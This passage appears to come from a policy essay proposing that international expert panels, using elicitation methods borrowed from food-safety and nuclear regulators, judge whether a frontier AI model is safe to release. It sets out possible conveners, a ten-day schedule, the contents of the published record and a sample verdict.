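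EFSA uses expert elicitation more selectively. Its 2014 guidance covers the Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke methods, and EFSA's *Minutes of the 21st web-meeting of the Working Group* (2014) list a Delphi case study in plant health, a Sheffield one in animal health and a Cooke one in biological hazards. *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* lists expert judgment as one of five ways to answer a question, alongside published studies, databases, models and new experiments. Assessors choose among the five when they plan the assessment. AI overseers could likewise give a panel only the questions that more test runs can't settle in the time available.

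EFSA also trains its own staff and experts from member states. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, report that the courses include a semi-formal method for existing working groups, which may suit overseers who need an answer quickly. Larger panels could use a process like the one in EFSA's *Delphi Study on Food Safety Priorities* to decide which risks to examine first. In the first round, 88 experts from 30 countries proposed 240 topics. In the next, they rated 30 to 40 topics in each of four areas and had to give reasons only for their two favourites.

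Food regulators have also kept estimates separate from losses. FSANZ (2024), the food standards agency for Australia and New Zealand, asked experts what share of illness from each of ten pathogens comes from particular foods. The agency planned to combine those shares with separate estimates of what the illnesses cost, so the experts did not have to price illness themselves. Panellists judging an AI model should not have to put a price on a cyberattack either.

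Neither field shows how several governments could agree on one verdict. The NRC decides alone, and in Europe the Commission is mainly responsible.

### Who could convene a panel

The most obvious convener is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have already run joint tests, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first guidance document, on good practice in evaluation, in July. Judging whether one company's model is safe enough would be much more sensitive, especially for the American member, whose government may not want foreign institutes to judge American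 companies.

A group of countries that want stronger oversight could also start without the whole network. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. In November a smaller group signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), agreeing that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

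BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as signatories. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts only seven companies, and adds that a public directory would collect non-sensitive test results. A panel's published record could go there too. But the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, so a developer could withdraw its cooperation if it expected a bad verdict.

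Britain's AISI has the staff and testing experience to convene a panel on its own, but its access to models depends on voluntary agreements, so a panel could lose that access before it finishes. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them.

The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI know the companies' systems much better than most outsiders, so they would make good panellists. A developer could bring several of them together within days, but it would be a poor convener because it chose them and has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Auditors who work for the developer would have a similar conflict of interest.

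According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. A panel's verdict may most easily gain some force through the companies' own policies. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which 9 of 12 published policies contained conditions for halting deployment. A company could add a condition that it will halt deployment if the panel's estimate exceeds an agreed level.

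It is unclear whether any overseer has used structured elicitation for a release decision. SaferAI's two studies and the Delphi on 24 risks were research exercises. A state institute or a developer may have used a similar procedure without announcing it.

For a first attempt, I think a few willing members of the network should convene the panel, with a facilitator who belongs to none of them. If they want a single verdict, their governments need to agree on a common cut-off before the first round. If the governments can't agree, the members can still publish a joint estimate and each apply its own cut-off.

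### A two-week panel

The guide to the IDEA protocol allows two to six weeks for the estimates and discussion, so ten working days is about the minimum. That schedule is feasible only if the overseers have already chosen the panellists, tested the questions, fixed the formula and cut-off, and negotiated permission to share confidential results.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The facilitator sends out the evidence pack and explains the questions on a call |
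| 2–4 | Panellists work alone and submit private estimates with rationales |
| 5 | The facilitator checks for misreadings, then sends out the charts and reasons |
| 6 | The panel holds a video call, and the developer's staff answer factual questions |
| 7 | Written discussion stays open, and the developer corrects any errors of fact |
| 8 | Panellists submit their second private estimates |
| 9 | The facilitator combines the estimates, officials reveal the cut-off, and the overseers' delegates meet to agree on the verdict |
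| 10 | The overseers publish the verdict and the record |

People can probably answer no more than ten questions carefully in three days. The schedule has no spare time, so the overseers should decide beforehand what to do if something goes wrong. If the developer changes the model during the panel, the panellists must either judge the old version or start again. If the discussion depends on a fact that a quick test could settle, the facilitator could extend the panel by up to five days, and the developer should agree in advance not to release the model during that time.

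The delegates may choose between a hold and a limited release on day 9, but they may not change the estimates. If they reject the verdict that the cut-off implies, they should say so and give their reasons. Otherwise readers will assume that the experts recommended whatever the governments decided.

### What the panel should publish

NRC requires documentation detailed enough for an outside reviewer to reproduce the analysis. For an AI panel, the record should contain:

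- the model version, its safeguards and the exact questions
- the panellists' names, who nominated them and what interests they declared
- a list of everything in the evidence pack, and the general nature of any evidence that panellists had to keep secret
- all first and second estimates and their rationales, under code numbers
- the official combined figure, and the results of other common formulas
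- the cut-off, with the assumed loss and the cost of holding
- the developer's corrections and any minority statement

The record should include both numbers and reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about how seals would behave in the cold. A reader who saw only "21%" could also underestimate the uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence visually where possible, since the executives who decide on deployment may have little technical background. A chart of the five estimates, with a line at the cut-off, would show most of what they need.

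A short verdict at the front of the record might read:

> We judged the 3 March version of Model X with the safeguards described in the evidence pack. Our five estimates of the probability that it has crossed the threshold were 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and their mean is 21%. The highest estimate reflects evidence that nobody monitors customers who reach the model through a cloud company. The mean is above the 12.5% cut-off our governments had agreed on, so we ask the developer to hold the general release. Two of us disagree and explain why in an annex. This verdict lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

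Without the expiry date, an old verdict could reassure people about a model that has changed since the panel judged it. NRC has a small team compare each earthquake study with new evidence before deciding whether to keep, revise or replace it. When a developer closes the gap in monitoring, AI overseers could similarly ask the panel to redo only the estimates that the change affects.
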